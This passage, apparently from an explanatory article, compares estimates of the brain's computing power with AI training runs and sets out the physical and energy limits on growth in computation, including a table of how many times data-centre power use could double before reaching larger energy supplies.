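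The main uncertainty is how much biological detail matters. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at under 10%. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating a brain would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second if a fairly simple model of each neuron is enough, but 10⁴³ if the computer has to follow individual molecules. If Penrose is right that the brain relies on uncomputable physics, no amount of computation would be enough.

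Landauer's limit implies that a brain running on 20 watts at 310 kelvin can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Unless brains compute reversibly, which seems unlikely in warm, noisy tissue, the very high figures must describe the computing needed to simulate a brain's chemistry, not the computing the brain does.

A brain doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,000 years to match a training run of 10²⁶ operations. At 10¹⁷ operations a second it would take about 30 years, and at 10¹³, the low end of the range Carlsmith considered, over 300,000. So the largest training runs probably already use more computation than a person does while growing up. If machines still lack some human abilities, a shortage of computing power in training is probably not the main reason.

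### What runs out first

A strict singularity is impossible if these limits are right, because the Margolus–Levitin theorem implies that infinite speed needs infinite energy, which no civilisation can collect. The limits are high enough, though, that they don't rule out an intelligence explosion. Even the 10⁴⁰ operations a second that a kilogram of ordinary matter might perform is 10¹⁹ times Carlsmith's high figure for a brain. In the growth equation, the physical limits would correspond to an extremely large M, although intelligence doesn't increase in proportion to computation.

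Other things will run out much sooner. The table shows how often data centres could double their 2025 power use before reaching some larger supplies:

| Supply | Power in watts | Doublings from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All the electricity the world generates | 3.5 × 10¹² | 6 |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 22 |
| The Sun's entire output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 53 |

The International Energy Agency expects data centres to make the first of these doublings by 2030. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are already limiting growth.

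Better chips can do more computation with the same electricity. The billionfold gap between today's computers and Landauer's limit leaves room for at most about 30 doublings in the efficiency of ordinary chips, though reversible computing could add more. If the flaw that Shimizu and colleagues found in memory cells is as common as they suspect, engineers will have to redesign the basic circuits to reach that limit.
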